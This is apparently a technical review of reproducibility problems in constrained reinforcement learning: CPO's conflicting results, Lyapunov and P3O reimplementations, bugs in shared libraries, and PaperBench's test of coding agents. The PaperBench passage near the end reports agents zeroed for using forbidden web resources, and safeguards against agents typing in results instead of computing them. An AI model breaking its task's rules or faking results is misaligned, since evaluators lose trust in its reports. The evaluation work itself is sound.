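Changing the cost limit changes how the algorithms behave. With a limit of 0, the cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier in an ordinary Lagrangian method can never fall. Its starting value and learning rate matter much more, because the algorithm can't correct a multiplier that is too high. *SB-TRPO* kept the default settings for its baselines and changed only the limit. If those defaults were chosen for a limit of 25, the comparison may understate how well the baselines could perform at 0.

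The choice of cost limit can change CPO's results substantially. *SB-TRPO* tested CPO with limits of 0 and 15 on a task where a car earns reward for driving in a circle between two boundaries. With a limit of 0, 99% of episodes had no violation, but the car mostly moved back and forth near the centre and earned almost nothing. With a limit of 15, only 54% of episodes had no violation. The paper concludes that on easier tasks like this one, a higher limit makes the baselines less safe without substantially improving their rewards. Yet CPO's "safe reward", which counts every episode with a violation as zero, rose from 0.96 to 8.3.

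On harder tasks, the cost limit may make little difference because the algorithm cannot meet it. On PointGoal2, PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 1.98 and a cost of 41 in OmniSafe, with a limit of 25. *SB-TRPO* reports a reward of 2.8 and a cost of 42 for the same algorithm, with a limit of 0 and twice as much training.

No method in *SB-TRPO* reached zero cost on that task. The paper's own method averaged a cost of 18, and 68% of its episodes had no violation. It therefore fails the paper's zero-cost constraint, though it would pass the usual limit of 25. Ray and colleagues rank any agent over the limit below any agent within it, so every method would fail by their rule if the limit were zero. *SB-TRPO* instead compares methods by the share of episodes without a violation and by safe reward. A reimplementer cannot calculate either measure from a published mean and standard deviation, because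 both require each episode's cost, and safe reward also requires each episode's reward.

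## Cases where a reimplementation disagreed with the paper

Reimplementations of CPO, P3O and a method based on Lyapunov functions all gave much less favourable results than the original papers reported. The cause is still uncertain in each case, even for CPO, whose original code is public and whose first author helped run the reimplementation experiments. The original code for the other two is hard to find, which makes the cause harder to identify.

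### CPO before and after Safety Gym

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the robot runs in a circle without leaving the safe zone, and in Gather, it collects apples while avoiding bombs. They tested five combinations of task and robot, using a simple point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and ran five seeds for the point robot and ten for the others.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian baseline that used the same trust-region step and line search. The two methods differed mainly in how they set the weight on the cost. CPO kept close to the cost limit in all five experiments, while PDO usually reached a safe policy only by the end of training. The case for CPO was therefore mostly that it was safer during training.

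In 2019, Ray and colleagues ran a new implementation of CPO on the 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks, with three seeds for each. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as fractions of plain PPO's result. "Violation" is how far the final cost exceeded the limit of 25, and "cost rate" covers all of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
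| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, while the two Lagrangian methods removed 97% or more. The Lagrangian methods earned less than half of CPO's reward, but they rank above it under the rule that any safe agent beats any unsafe one. CPO's cost rate during training was also about two and a half times theirs, although it was supposed to have the advantage there. Ray and colleagues wrote that the reliability of the Lagrangian methods "contradicts" the 2017 result. With 54 runs per algorithm, the gap is far too large for unlucky seeds to explain.

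The averages hide large differences between the robots, though.

| Robot | CPO reward | CPO violation | TRPO-Lagrangian reward | TRPO-Lagrangian violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

The four-legged Doggo robot accounts for 60% of CPO's total violation. On its six tasks, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which ignores the cost. The Lagrangian methods kept to the limit there, but perhaps only because the robot never learned to walk. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's reward, and PPO-Lagrangian earned none. The Point and Car robots give a fairer comparison, and CPO still did worse on them. It removed less than two thirds of the excess cost, while TRPO-Lagrangian removed nearly all of it and earned a reasonable reward.

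### Why CPO did worse

Ray and colleagues inferred that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than those CPO had been tested on before. This is plausible because the cost in Circle depends only on whether the robot has crossed one of two fixed lines, whereas a Safety Gym robot has to get around obstacles that are placed differently in each episode. But their argument is partly circular, since CPO's failure is itself the evidence that the tasks are harder. Difficulty alone also can't explain why the Lagrangian methods worked.

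Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors. CPO predicts a new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited, and the prediction can be wrong. In his 2021 thesis, Achiam adds that CPO kept its predicted cost within the limit in the experiments, and surmises that the prediction was at fault, though the thesis's introduction presents this as a finding. The predicted cost staying within the limit makes a fault in the solver or the line search less likely, but a bug in the prediction would produce the same pattern as an approximation error. For example, normalising the cost advantages could make the logged prediction meet the limit while the true cost stayed too high. The 2019 code is public, so readers can check it for such bugs.

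Approximation errors could also explain the difference between the algorithms. Suppose CPO predicts that an update will reduce the cost from 35 to 25, but the cost stays at 35. CPO computes the next update from scratch, so it can repeat the error and remain at 35 indefinitely. A Lagrangian method keeps raising its multiplier until the measured cost falls, so it needs accurate measurements but not accurate predictions. Nobody has shown that this happened in Safety Gym, but it fits the results well.

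Tuning might also explain the disagreement. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues gave PDO, the Lagrangian baseline, the same settings as CPO wherever possible. They tried only two learning rates for its multiplier, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. They also tried a starting multiplier of 1,000 on the point robot's tasks, which kept the agent safe but could greatly reduce its reward. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warned that their results did not show the best that any of them could do. Perhaps PDO was badly tuned in 2017, or CPO was in 2019, or both. Achiam writes in his thesis that reported differences between deep learning methods often come from "subtle and undeclared differences in tuning", though he doesn't apply the remark to CPO.

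### The missing failure predictor

The 2019 version of CPO also lacked cost shaping. For cost shaping, the 2017 program used a small network, the failure predictor, to estimate danger, and added the estimates to the cost. Because the limit applied to this larger total, the agent had to keep its true cost lower, which gave it a safety margin. Ray and colleagues do not test how much leaving out the predictor mattered.

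The 2017 results suggest that cost shaping mattered little on easy tasks, since CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without it. Achiam and colleagues never used cost shaping on Point-Gather, where episodes last only 15 steps, and CPO still tracked the limit almost exactly.

That doesn't show the predictor would have been unimportant in Safety Gym. If the approximation errors were larger there, the margin would have helped more. But the predictor also has to learn from experience, and it may be less accurate when the layout keeps changing. The Lagrangian methods had no predictor either, so its absence can't be the whole reason they beat CPO, but it could account for much of CPO's violation.

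The original code could have tested several of these explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Is the 2017 code needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Run the 2019 program on the 2017 tasks | Only to match the tasks exactly |
| Errors in the predicted cost | Compare predicted and measured cost after every update | No |
| Badly tuned baseline in 2017 | Try more learning rates for PDO on its original tasks | Yes |
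| Missing failure predictor | Run the 2017 program in Safety Gym with and without it | Yes, or a rebuilt predictor |
| Bug in one of the programs | Run both programs on the same task | Yes |

The Safety Gym paper reports no runs of the 2017 program. A shared task would not have been hard to find, since Safety Gym's software includes a Circle task similar to the 2017 one. Ray and colleagues kept that task for debugging and left it out of the benchmark.

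The experiments show that CPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods is not general. On a broad set of tasks, at least one reasonable version of CPO, without the predictor, controls cost much worse than simple Lagrangian methods do. This gives no reason to think that the 2017 numbers were wrong, because the experiments used a different program and different tasks. We still don't know how much of the reversal came from the tasks, the tuning or the missing predictor.

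### A third result for CPO

Another comparison makes CPO's record even harder to interpret. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the 12 Safety Gym tasks that involve reaching a goal or pushing a box, and measured the share of policies during training that broke the cost limit. Held also co-wrote the CPO paper. The table averages the results by type of robot, with reward again as a fraction of PPO's.

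| Robots | CPO reward | CPO unsafe policies | PPO-Lagrangian reward | PPO-Lagrangian unsafe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point and Car (8 tasks) | 0.21 | 55% | 0.47 | 53% |
| Doggo (4 tasks) | 0.005 | 0% | 0.04 | 56% |

In 2019, CPO earned far more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on Point and Car, about 0.90 against 0.36. In Sikchi and colleagues' reimplementation, it earned less than half as much as PPO-Lagrangian. The 2019 averages also include the button-pressing tasks, but these make up only a third of the total and could not explain the reversal on their own. On Doggo, CPO broke the limit by more than PPO in 2019, but in the reimplementation it never broke the limit and earned almost no reward. Shorter training may explain part of this. Sikchi and colleagues trained for 20 million steps, compared with 100 million for Doggo in 2019, so their robots may not have learned to walk.

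PPO-Lagrangian's figure of 53% for unsafe policies is compatible with the tiny violations that Ray and colleagues found. A Lagrangian method that holds its cost close to the limit will be slightly over it about half the time, and this measure counts a cost of 26 the same as a cost of 200.

Sikchi and colleagues also conclude that CPO keeps its cost down mostly through backtracking, the recovery rule for policies that have become unsafe, and much less through the constrained update it is known for. If so, CPO behaves a lot like an algorithm that ignores the cost until the cost is too high and then ignores the reward. But mismatched units, like those in OmniSafe's program, can produce the same behaviour. To tell whether the conclusion applies to CPO or only to one program, someone would have to repeat the analysis with a version whose units are known to be right.

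### A stand-in for CPO

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, proposed a different way to keep an agent safe during training. Their method replaces the limit on a whole episode with a condition on every state. It starts from a policy that is already safe, with an expected cost of D, and divides the unused budget d − D into an allowance of

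(1 − γ)(d − D)

for each state. The new policy may not raise the expected future cost at any state by more than this allowance. With γ = 0.99, d = 25 and D = 15, the allowance is 0.1. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system stays stable, and which here provide the proof that a policy meeting the condition everywhere also meets the original limit.

The paper has two versions of the method. Parameter projection adjusts the policy network so it satisfies the condition on average over the sampled states. Action projection adds a "safety layer", which moves the network's proposed action just far enough to satisfy the condition. Both versions can use either PPO or DDPG, an algorithm that also learns from stored past experience.

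Chow and colleagues ran experiments on Point-Circle, Point-Gather and Ant-Gather, all from the CPO paper, but replaced the original CPO with SPPO, which they said "preserves the essence of CPO". They explained that CPO's line search takes a lot of computation, and that they wanted a version they could train by backpropagation so that they could compare it fairly with their other methods. They did not say that CPO's code was unavailable.

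SPPO is also one of the paper's own methods, the PPO version of parameter projection. Chow and colleagues justify using it to represent CPO by showing that the Lyapunov condition, averaged over states, reduces to CPO's cost constraint. But SPPO still differs from CPO in ways that could affect safety. It penalizes large updates, whereas CPO sets a fixed limit on their size. It also has no line search, so it might accept updates that CPO would have shortened or rejected.

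Chow and colleagues found that action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the constraint less. They also conclude that it learns more effectively than CPO, but their evidence doesn't support this because they didn't run CPO, which might have done better or worse than SPPO. Running CPO on the three shared tasks would have tested that conclusion and shown whether their version matched the 2017 results.

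### Rebuilding the Lyapunov method

Gu's list has no code for the Lyapunov method. Sikchi and colleagues, who wanted to use the method as a baseline, say that the original implementation was unavailable, so they rebuilt it "to the best of our abilities".

Anyone reimplementing SDDPG first has to decide which method to rebuild. Chow and colleagues use the name for parameter projection with DDPG and call the action-projection version SDDPG-modular. Sikchi and colleagues rebuilt action projection but list it as SDDPG, so a reader who compares SDDPG across the two papers is comparing different algorithms.

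Reimplementers also have to choose how to set the allowance. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) say that the method requires solving a linear program at every step of policy evaluation, and that heuristics can replace the linear program but lose the theoretical guarantees. Sikchi and colleagues used the simple allowance above, which is the same at every state. An allowance that varied by state might behave quite differently.

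The safety layer formula printed in Chow and colleagues also has a sign error. When a proposed action would raise the predicted cost by too much, the layer should move the action against g, the direction in which the cost rises fastest, but the printed formula adds a positive multiple of g. For example, if the allowance is 0.1 and the proposed action would raise the cost by 0.3, the correct layer reduces the increase to 0.1, while the printed formula makes it 0.5. Satija and colleagues use a similar layer, and their formula has the correct minus sign. The mistake is easy to find by solving the layer's small optimisation problem again, but someone who copied the formula would get a layer that makes unsafe actions more dangerous.

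Another difficulty appears only when the program runs. Action projection defines each safe policy by correcting actions relative to the previous safe policy, which in turn depends on the one before it. Sikchi and colleagues found that they would have to keep every earlier policy in memory. The original method avoids this with policy distillation, which trains a single new network to imitate the whole chain of policies. A reimplementer therefore has to get another training procedure and its settings right.

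The rebuilt method did not control cost well. On the eight Point and Car tasks, an average of 49% of its policies during training were unsafe, and it earned 30% of PPO's reward. PointGoal2 was the worst, with 98% unsafe. Sikchi and colleagues discount that task because they could not get a safe policy there even by training on the cost alone. Without PointGoal2, the average is still 42%.

Chow and colleagues had reported that their methods quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it there in simulated locomotion tasks. These results do not directly contradict the reimplementation's, because the two papers have no task in common. The rebuilt version may contain errors, or the original may have worked only on easier tasks. Chow and colleagues also found that none of their algorithms got under the limit in a simulated navigation task with realistic sensors, where a robot had to reach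 distant goals without hitting obstacles too hard. This lends some support to the second explanation. Running the rebuilt program on Point-Circle or Point-Gather would help show which explanation is right, since its results could be compared with the published learning curves for those tasks.

### P3O in OmniSafe

P3O, a variant of PPO that adds a penalty only when the predicted cost is over the limit, also shows a gap between the paper and the reimplementation. Its 2022 paper reported better rewards and better constraint satisfaction than leading algorithms on a set of constrained locomotion tasks. In OmniSafe, it earned a reward of 1.6 ± 3.01 on PointGoal1, with a cost of 31.1 ± 80.03. That reward is the lowest among the 16 constrained methods with OmniSafe results on this task. The next lowest is 7.06, and CPO earned 20.46 with a cost of 28.84.

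P3O had the same problem on the other seven navigation tasks. Its average cost was over the limit of 25 on all of them, and its reward was never above 0.4, while plain PPO earned at least 17 on each.

The reimplementation did much better on the six speed-limit tasks. It kept to the limit on four of them, with rewards ranging from 38 for the Swimmer robot to 2,714 for Walker2d. One of the four was Hopper, where its reward was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's (1,232 against 962), so the code is probably not broken throughout.

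One possible explanation is that the penalty applies earlier in the navigation tasks than in the speed-limit tasks. A robot that has not yet learned to run is under the speed limit, so the penalty is off and the agent can learn to earn reward first. In a navigation task, an untrained robot may wander into hazards from the beginning, which turns the penalty on. If the penalty weight is too high, or a mistake in units makes the excess cost look too large, the agent may learn to avoid moving before it learns to reach goals. Such an agent would mostly stay put but sometimes get stuck in a hazard, which would fit the very uneven costs on PointGoal1. If 13% of episodes had a cost of about 237 and the rest had none, the mean and standard deviation would match the published ones.

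These results cannot be compared with the P3O paper's own numbers. All of OmniSafe's tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, which appeared in 2023, a year after the paper, so the paper has no scores for the same versions of the tasks. OmniSafe's results show only that its program, with its settings, fails on navigation. The evidence is stronger for the low reward than for the violation on PointGoal1. If the cost reported there is an average over 50 episodes, its standard error is about 11, and the true mean could well be under the limit of 25.

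The fault could lie in P3O, in OmniSafe's program or in the chosen penalty weight. OmniSafe's code is public, so a reader could check the units and try smaller weights on PointGoal1. If a smaller weight restored the reward and kept the cost within the limit, the algorithm would probably not be at fault. If no weight worked, the fault could still lie in either P3O or OmniSafe's program, because Gu's list has no original code for P3O to run on the same task for comparison.

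## Shared libraries of reimplemented algorithms

Since 2019, shared libraries have taken over much of the reimplementation that research groups used to do separately. Researchers can download a library's algorithms and use them as baselines, so P3O's failure on navigation tasks in OmniSafe affects people who have never read the P3O paper. These libraries save a great deal of work, but a mistake in one can reach everyone who uses it.

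### Seven libraries

OpenAI released the Safety Starter Agents along with Safety Gym in 2019. The library contains the five programs used for the Safety Gym results: PPO, TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO without its failure predictor. OpenAI gave reproducibility as one reason for the release in its announcement of *Safety Gym*. The code aged quickly because it depends on the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning framework. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *OmniSafe* that this version has been obsolete for years and that nobody has maintained the library since its release.

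Later developers started again for various reasons. Gronauer (2022) wanted the tasks in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* to run on free software, since the MuJoCo simulator was still proprietary, and wrote a separate set of algorithms for them, RL-Safety-Algorithms. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare reinforcement learning with traditional control engineering on the same simulated carts and drones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote *SafeRL-Kit* because they needed algorithms for autonomous driving that could use less data by learning from stored experience.

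Ji and colleagues published SafePO together with Safety-Gymnasium and put each SafePO algorithm in a single file. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) implements seven safe algorithms on top of TRPO, so that they would differ only in how they handle cost. OmniSafe, from the same Peking University group as SafePO, also includes methods that learn from stored data or from a learned model of the task.

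| Library | Main safe algorithms | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Starter Agents | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO | Compared conclusions with the CPO paper, which they contradicted |
| safe-control-gym | Safety layer, two methods for resisting disturbances | None against original code |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | TRPO-Lagrangian, PDO, CPO, PCPO | None against original code |
| SafeRL-Kit | Safety layer, Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method, FAC | None against original code |
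| SafePO | CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP, several Lagrangian methods | Line-by-line comparison with public code, and results from other programs |
| GUARD | CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, FAC, IPO, two safety layers | Compared trends with figures in earlier papers |
| OmniSafe | CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP, IPO, P3O, Sauté, several Lagrangian methods | Compared ordinary algorithms with two general libraries |

(PCPO is a variant of CPO that first improves the reward and then moves the policy back towards the cost limit. FAC, or Feasible Actor-Critic, trains a network to choose a separate multiplier for each state.)

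### Testing without a reference

Programmers normally test a program by comparing its output with a known correct answer. If the original code is available, it can supply that answer at every stage. The programmer runs the original and the reimplementation on the same batch of data and compares the advantages, the gradients and the final parameter update. If the numbers diverge, the difference between the programs is in the first stage where they do. Without the original code, the only reference is usually a learning curve in the paper, which depends on every part of the experiment.

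Comparing a reimplementation's results with the original paper's requires a task that both used. The OmniSafe paper by Ji and colleagues reports that rigorous tests in Safety Gym and on speed-limit tasks confirmed that the algorithms' results were consistent with the original papers. It prints no figures for this and refers readers to the online documentation. The confirmation is hard to interpret for CPO, because the 2017 CPO paper predates both sets of tasks and so has no results on them.

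SafePO has the most informative check. Ji and colleagues compared their programs line by line with public code where a widely accepted version existed, then compared results on ten tasks with those of the Starter Agents and Gronauer's library. For FOCOPS, an algorithm from 2020 that computes the best permitted update and then fits the policy network to it, they also ran the original implementation. The table gives the reward as a fraction of plain PPO's and, in brackets, the cost as a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 exceeds the limit. The last row averages six speed-limit tasks.

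| Task | FOCOPS, SafePO | FOCOPS, original | CPO, SafePO | CPO, Starter Agents | CPO, Gronauer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.04 (1.21) | 0.53 (6.02) | 0.08 (1.75) | 0.34 (3.65) | −0.06 (3.30) |
| CarGoal1 | 0.52 (0.93) | 0.79 (2.45) | 0.78 (1.63) | 0.94 (2.49) | 0.46 (1.25) |
| PointButton1 | 0.25 (1.53) | 0.70 (3.74) | 0.12 (1.61) | 0.70 (3.01) | 0.03 (3.25) |
| PointGoal1 | 0.56 (1.32) | 0.81 (1.53) | 0.78 (1.10) | 0.81 (1.99) | 0.28 (2.05) |
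| Speed limits | 0.55 (0.66) | 0.60 (0.47) | 0.54 (0.49) | 0.31 (1.02) | 0.30 (0.84) |

The two versions of FOCOPS give fairly similar results on the speed-limit tasks, which come from the FOCOPS paper, but different results on navigation. On CarButton1, the original had 13 times the reward and five times the cost of the rebuilt version. The original program's settings may suit only the tasks used in the paper, or the rebuilt version may treat the cost differently. Because the original code exists, someone could find out by running both programs on the same data.

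For CPO, the table compares three reimplementations with one another. All three broke the cost limit on all four navigation tasks, which supports Ray and colleagues' finding that CPO struggles on these tasks. But their rewards on PointButton1 ranged from 3% to 70% of PPO's. These numbers alone cannot show which program, if any, is closest to the original 2017 CPO. The three are also not fully independent, because Gronauer followed Ray and colleagues in leaving out cost shaping.

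The SafePO paper concludes that its programs match or outperform other implementations. It scores each program by dividing average reward by average cost. This ratio keeps rising as the cost falls further below the limit, although a constrained problem only requires the cost to stay within the limit. SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64, against 0.41 for the older version in the Starter Agents, but the older version stayed within the limit on all four navigation tasks, while SafePO's exceeded it on two. Outperforming another implementation also does not show that a program is correct, because a reimplementation that gets a higher reward than the original has failed to reproduce it too.

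Zhao and colleagues relied on a looser comparison for GUARD. For example, they observed that CPO kept a high reward but became unsafe with complicated robots, and noted that earlier papers had found the same. Comparing trends this way can expose a badly broken program, but many different programs, including some with errors, could produce the same trend.

### Tests that need no original code

Developers can create their own reference answers by solving small problems exactly. CPO's update suits this approach, and an automatic test built on the two-parameter example used earlier would catch OmniSafe's sign error in a fraction of a second.

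That test would not catch OmniSafe's other error, the mismatched units, because the mismatch occurs before the solver runs. A test for the units has to start from recorded episodes with known costs and check the values of both c and b. Ji, Zhou and colleagues report that OmniSafe's code underwent thorough unit testing, meaning small automatic tests like these, but those tests evidently didn't cover these two cases.

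A similar test works for whole algorithms. If a task has only a few states and known transition probabilities, linear programming can compute the highest reward that any policy can earn within the cost limit. A rebuilt algorithm should come close to that reward while keeping to the limit. This test would distinguish a program that solves the constrained problem from one that doesn't, but it would not show that the program behaves like the original during training, since different algorithms can arrive at the same final policy.

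### PPO in three libraries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Peter Henderson and colleagues, 2018) became the standard reference on how fragile results in the field can be. Henderson and colleagues ran several public implementations of TRPO and DDPG and found that the choice of codebase could change the results dramatically. The papers often did not report the differences between implementations. Yuan and colleagues cite the study for its finding that results can also depend on settings and random seeds.

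OmniSafe's documentation contains a newer example. To show that their code was credible, the developers compared their versions of four ordinary algorithms, which ignore cost, with those in two general-purpose libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. The table gives OmniSafe's mean reward and standard deviation for two of those algorithms on two simulated robots, the running HalfCheetah and the snake-like Swimmer.

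| Robot and algorithm | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 3,507 ± 1,564 | 6,299 ± 1,692 | 5,075 ± 2,225 |
| HalfCheetah, TRPO | 3,313 ± 1,049 | 4,256 ± 1,054 | 7,185 ± 3,651 |
| Swimmer, PPO | 113 ± 20 | 38 ± 9 | 274 ± 88 |
| Swimmer, TRPO | 105 ± 31 | 37 ± 4 | 259 ± 125 |

The documentation gives neither the training length for this comparison nor the settings of the other two libraries. OmniSafe's PPO earned 6,922 on HalfCheetah after 10 million steps, so the 3,507 in this comparison probably comes from a much shorter run. If Tianshou's agents trained for longer, that alone might explain their lead.

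Training length does not explain the Swimmer results as easily, since OmniSafe's PPO reached only 120 there after 10 million steps. PPO and TRPO earned almost the same reward within each library, but both earned about seven times as much in Stable-Baselines3 as in Tianshou. This suggests that the gap comes from something the two algorithms share, such as the discount factor or observation scaling, rather than an error in PPO itself.

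On the other four robots, OmniSafe's PPO scored highest, narrowly on Walker2d and by a wide margin on Hopper and Ant. The gap is even larger for the plain policy gradient method, where OmniSafe's version scored 2,769 on Ant and Tianshou's scored 145. Because this is the simplest of the four algorithms, a 19-fold difference suggests that the two programs differ in much more than small details. The table may also contain a copying error, because it lists the same mean, 3,372.59, for two Tianshou algorithms on Walker2d.

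These comparisons are some evidence that OmniSafe's unconstrained algorithms can learn, but they barely test its constrained ones. Plain PPO doesn't use a cost critic, a multiplier or a cost limit, so a programmer could reverse the sign of the multiplier update without changing any number in the table. TRPO shares some difficult code with CPO, including the conjugate gradient method, and a good TRPO result is evidence that this code works. But TRPO never uses c, b or ν, the quantities that OmniSafe's CPO gets wrong.

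A weak implementation of PPO can also make a constrained algorithm look better than it is, because papers often report the constrained algorithm's reward as a fraction of PPO's. On the Swimmer task, OmniSafe's CPO earned a reward of 65, which is 55% of what OmniSafe's PPO earned but only 24% of what Stable-Baselines3's PPO earned.

### One name, several algorithms

Libraries often change an algorithm to fit their common framework. The safety layer, which corrects an unsafe action before the robot carries it out, exists in at least three versions. The original method trains a cost model in advance on separately collected data. Yuan and colleagues kept this training stage and added the layer to PPO. Zhang and colleagues added it to TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and trained the cost model alongside the policy. GUARD trains the agent with plain TRPO for the first third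 of training and uses the data from that phase to train the cost model.

Results for the safety layer also differ. Yuan and colleagues found that, with enough training on a task where a cart balances a pole, PPO with a safety layer satisfied constraints about as well as methods from control engineering. Zhang and colleagues found the safety layer one of the less effective methods for driving. In GUARD, it worked well on a drone and a simple robot arm but led to high costs on the four-legged Ant. These findings may all be right because the tasks differ, but a paper that reports beating "the safety layer" needs to specify which version.

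Zhang and colleagues made a more substantial change to Recovery RL, in which a second policy takes over when danger seems likely. The original method assumes that an episode ends at the first violation. They removed this condition because their agents couldn't learn to drive with it. On a task with a speed limit, the modified method broke the limit on an average of 187 out of 500 steps, compared with about 5 for the paper's new method. They disclose the change, but someone who saw only the results table would attribute the 187 to the original Recovery RL.

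IPO's logarithmic barrier works only while the cost is below the limit, but GUARD sets the limit to zero for every algorithm, and the cost can't be negative. GUARD's implementation of IPO must therefore use some other rule throughout training. GUARD ranks IPO last among its three Lagrangian-type methods on both reward and safety, but this may reflect the substitute rule more than the published algorithm.

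### Gains from sharing

A common framework removes many accidental differences between implementations. In GUARD, every algorithm has the same network size, learning rate and trust region, so a difference in cost probably comes from the safety method. When each group writes its own baselines, the difference could instead come from details of PPO or TRPO that papers leave out.

Shared code also makes large comparisons practical. OmniSafe's documentation gives results for 16 constrained algorithms on 14 tasks, and its users can start a training run with a few lines of code. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) compares a new method with eight earlier ones, all of which are in OmniSafe. The researchers may have used OmniSafe, since few teams would have time to rebuild eight algorithms from the original papers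 for a single comparison, but the overlap does not prove it.

Public library code is also easier to correct. Anyone can read OmniSafe's CPO code and find the mismatched units. If a research group had made the same mistake in a private reimplementation, readers would have seen only a poor result for CPO.

### Dependence on a few codebases

Three of the seven libraries draw on Spinning Up, a collection of teaching code from OpenAI. Ray and colleagues based the PPO in the Starter Agents on it. Yuan and colleagues adapted their PPO and SAC from Spinning Up and Stable-Baselines. Zhao and colleagues built GUARD on Spinning Up, Safety Gym and SafeRL-Kit. An unusual choice in Spinning Up could therefore appear in all three libraries.

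SafePO and OmniSafe are even more closely connected. The same three people led the development of both, and the libraries' results overlap. Dividing OmniSafe's PPO costs on the six speed-limit tasks by the limit of 25 gives the figures in SafePO's table to two decimal places, from 38.33 for Ant to 6.61 for Swimmer. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so both sets of figures probably come from the same PPO runs. Since SafePO's table expresses every reward relative to PPO, an unlucky PPO run would distort the reward scores of all its constrained algorithms.

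Research papers build on these libraries. Milosevic and colleagues took their baseline settings from the Safety-Gymnasium paper, and *SB-TRPO* left its baselines at their defaults apart from the cost limit. If ten papers run the same faulty implementation of CPO, they may all report that CPO breaks the cost limit, and a reader could mistake one repeated error for ten independent confirmations. The people most likely to run the code are those proposing a new algorithm, and they have little reason to investigate a poor baseline result because a weak baseline is easier to beat.

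Weak default settings can distort results as much as bugs can. Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings for each constrained algorithm on each of 16 tasks, and found that no combination consistently kept to the cost limit across all tasks. With separately tuned settings, CPO met the limit on 13 of the 16 tasks without cost shaping. Gronauer attributes this partly to gradually reducing random exploration to zero during training, and suggests that constant exploration explains why CPO exceeded the limit in Safety Gym.

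That may also help explain CPO's poor showing in 2019, though Gronauer's tasks were different and the trust regions were at most a tenth of the size used in the 2017 paper. Each score was the best of nine, chosen using the same four seeds that produced it, which makes every algorithm look somewhat better than it would in a fresh test. When Ji and colleagues ran Gronauer's CPO on four navigation tasks for the SafePO comparison, it exceeded the limit on all of them.

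The best optimiser for the Lagrange multiplier depended on the algorithm. Adam made the cost oscillate more than plain gradient steps did in TRPO-Lagrangian, but it reduced constraint violations in PDO, another Lagrangian method. Using the same default optimiser for both in a shared library would put one of them at a disadvantage.

Gronauer recommends testing new algorithms over a grid of settings instead of relying on defaults. This is sound advice, but testing a grid takes up much of the time that a library saves. A grid of nine combinations with four seeds each takes 36 training runs for one algorithm on one task, or 576 runs for all 16 tasks. A quicker precaution is to run the most important baseline from two libraries with separate origins. If the results disagree, the paper can report both so that readers know the baseline is uncertain.

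When a library's developers fix an error, later papers get a better baseline, but the tables in earlier papers still show the old results. Two papers can therefore report different costs for "CPO from OmniSafe" on the same task and both be accurate. Readers can trace the difference to the fix only if each paper gives the exact version of the library it used.

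## Reimplementation by AI agents

A shared library only helps with algorithms that its developers have already reimplemented. If a new paper has no code, a researcher can now give it to a coding agent, a program built on a language model that reads documents, writes code and runs experiments with little supervision. Since 2025, several groups have measured how well coding agents do this.

### PaperBench

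*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave coding agents 20 papers from ICML 2024 and asked them to rebuild the experiments from scratch. The team, mostly at OpenAI, started from the conference's Spotlight and Oral papers. It dropped those that needed several machines, closed models or new human data, and those whose text lacked the detail needed to replicate the results. It then contacted 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help.

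Each coding agent received the paper and an addendum in which the authors cleared up ambiguities. It could browse the web, but it was not allowed to use the original code or other people's replications. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and gave 10 of their 646 runs a score of zero for using them. Each agent had to submit its code with a script that runs all the experiments. The testers ran the script on a fresh machine, which let them distinguish computed results from numbers the agent had typed in.

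Two engineers drafted a grading rubric for each paper, and one of the paper's authors checked it. A rubric is a tree that splits "the core contributions have been reproduced" into smaller and smaller requirements. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements in total, and each is marked pass or fail. One requirement for a reinforcement learning paper is that the program rescales each reward to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down. The requirements cover the code, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. An attempt's score is the weighted share of requirements it passes.

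Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so a language model graded the attempts for about $66 each. Its grades had an F1 score of 0.83 when checked against human grades, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.49. On requirements about the code, its F1 score was lower, at 0.72.

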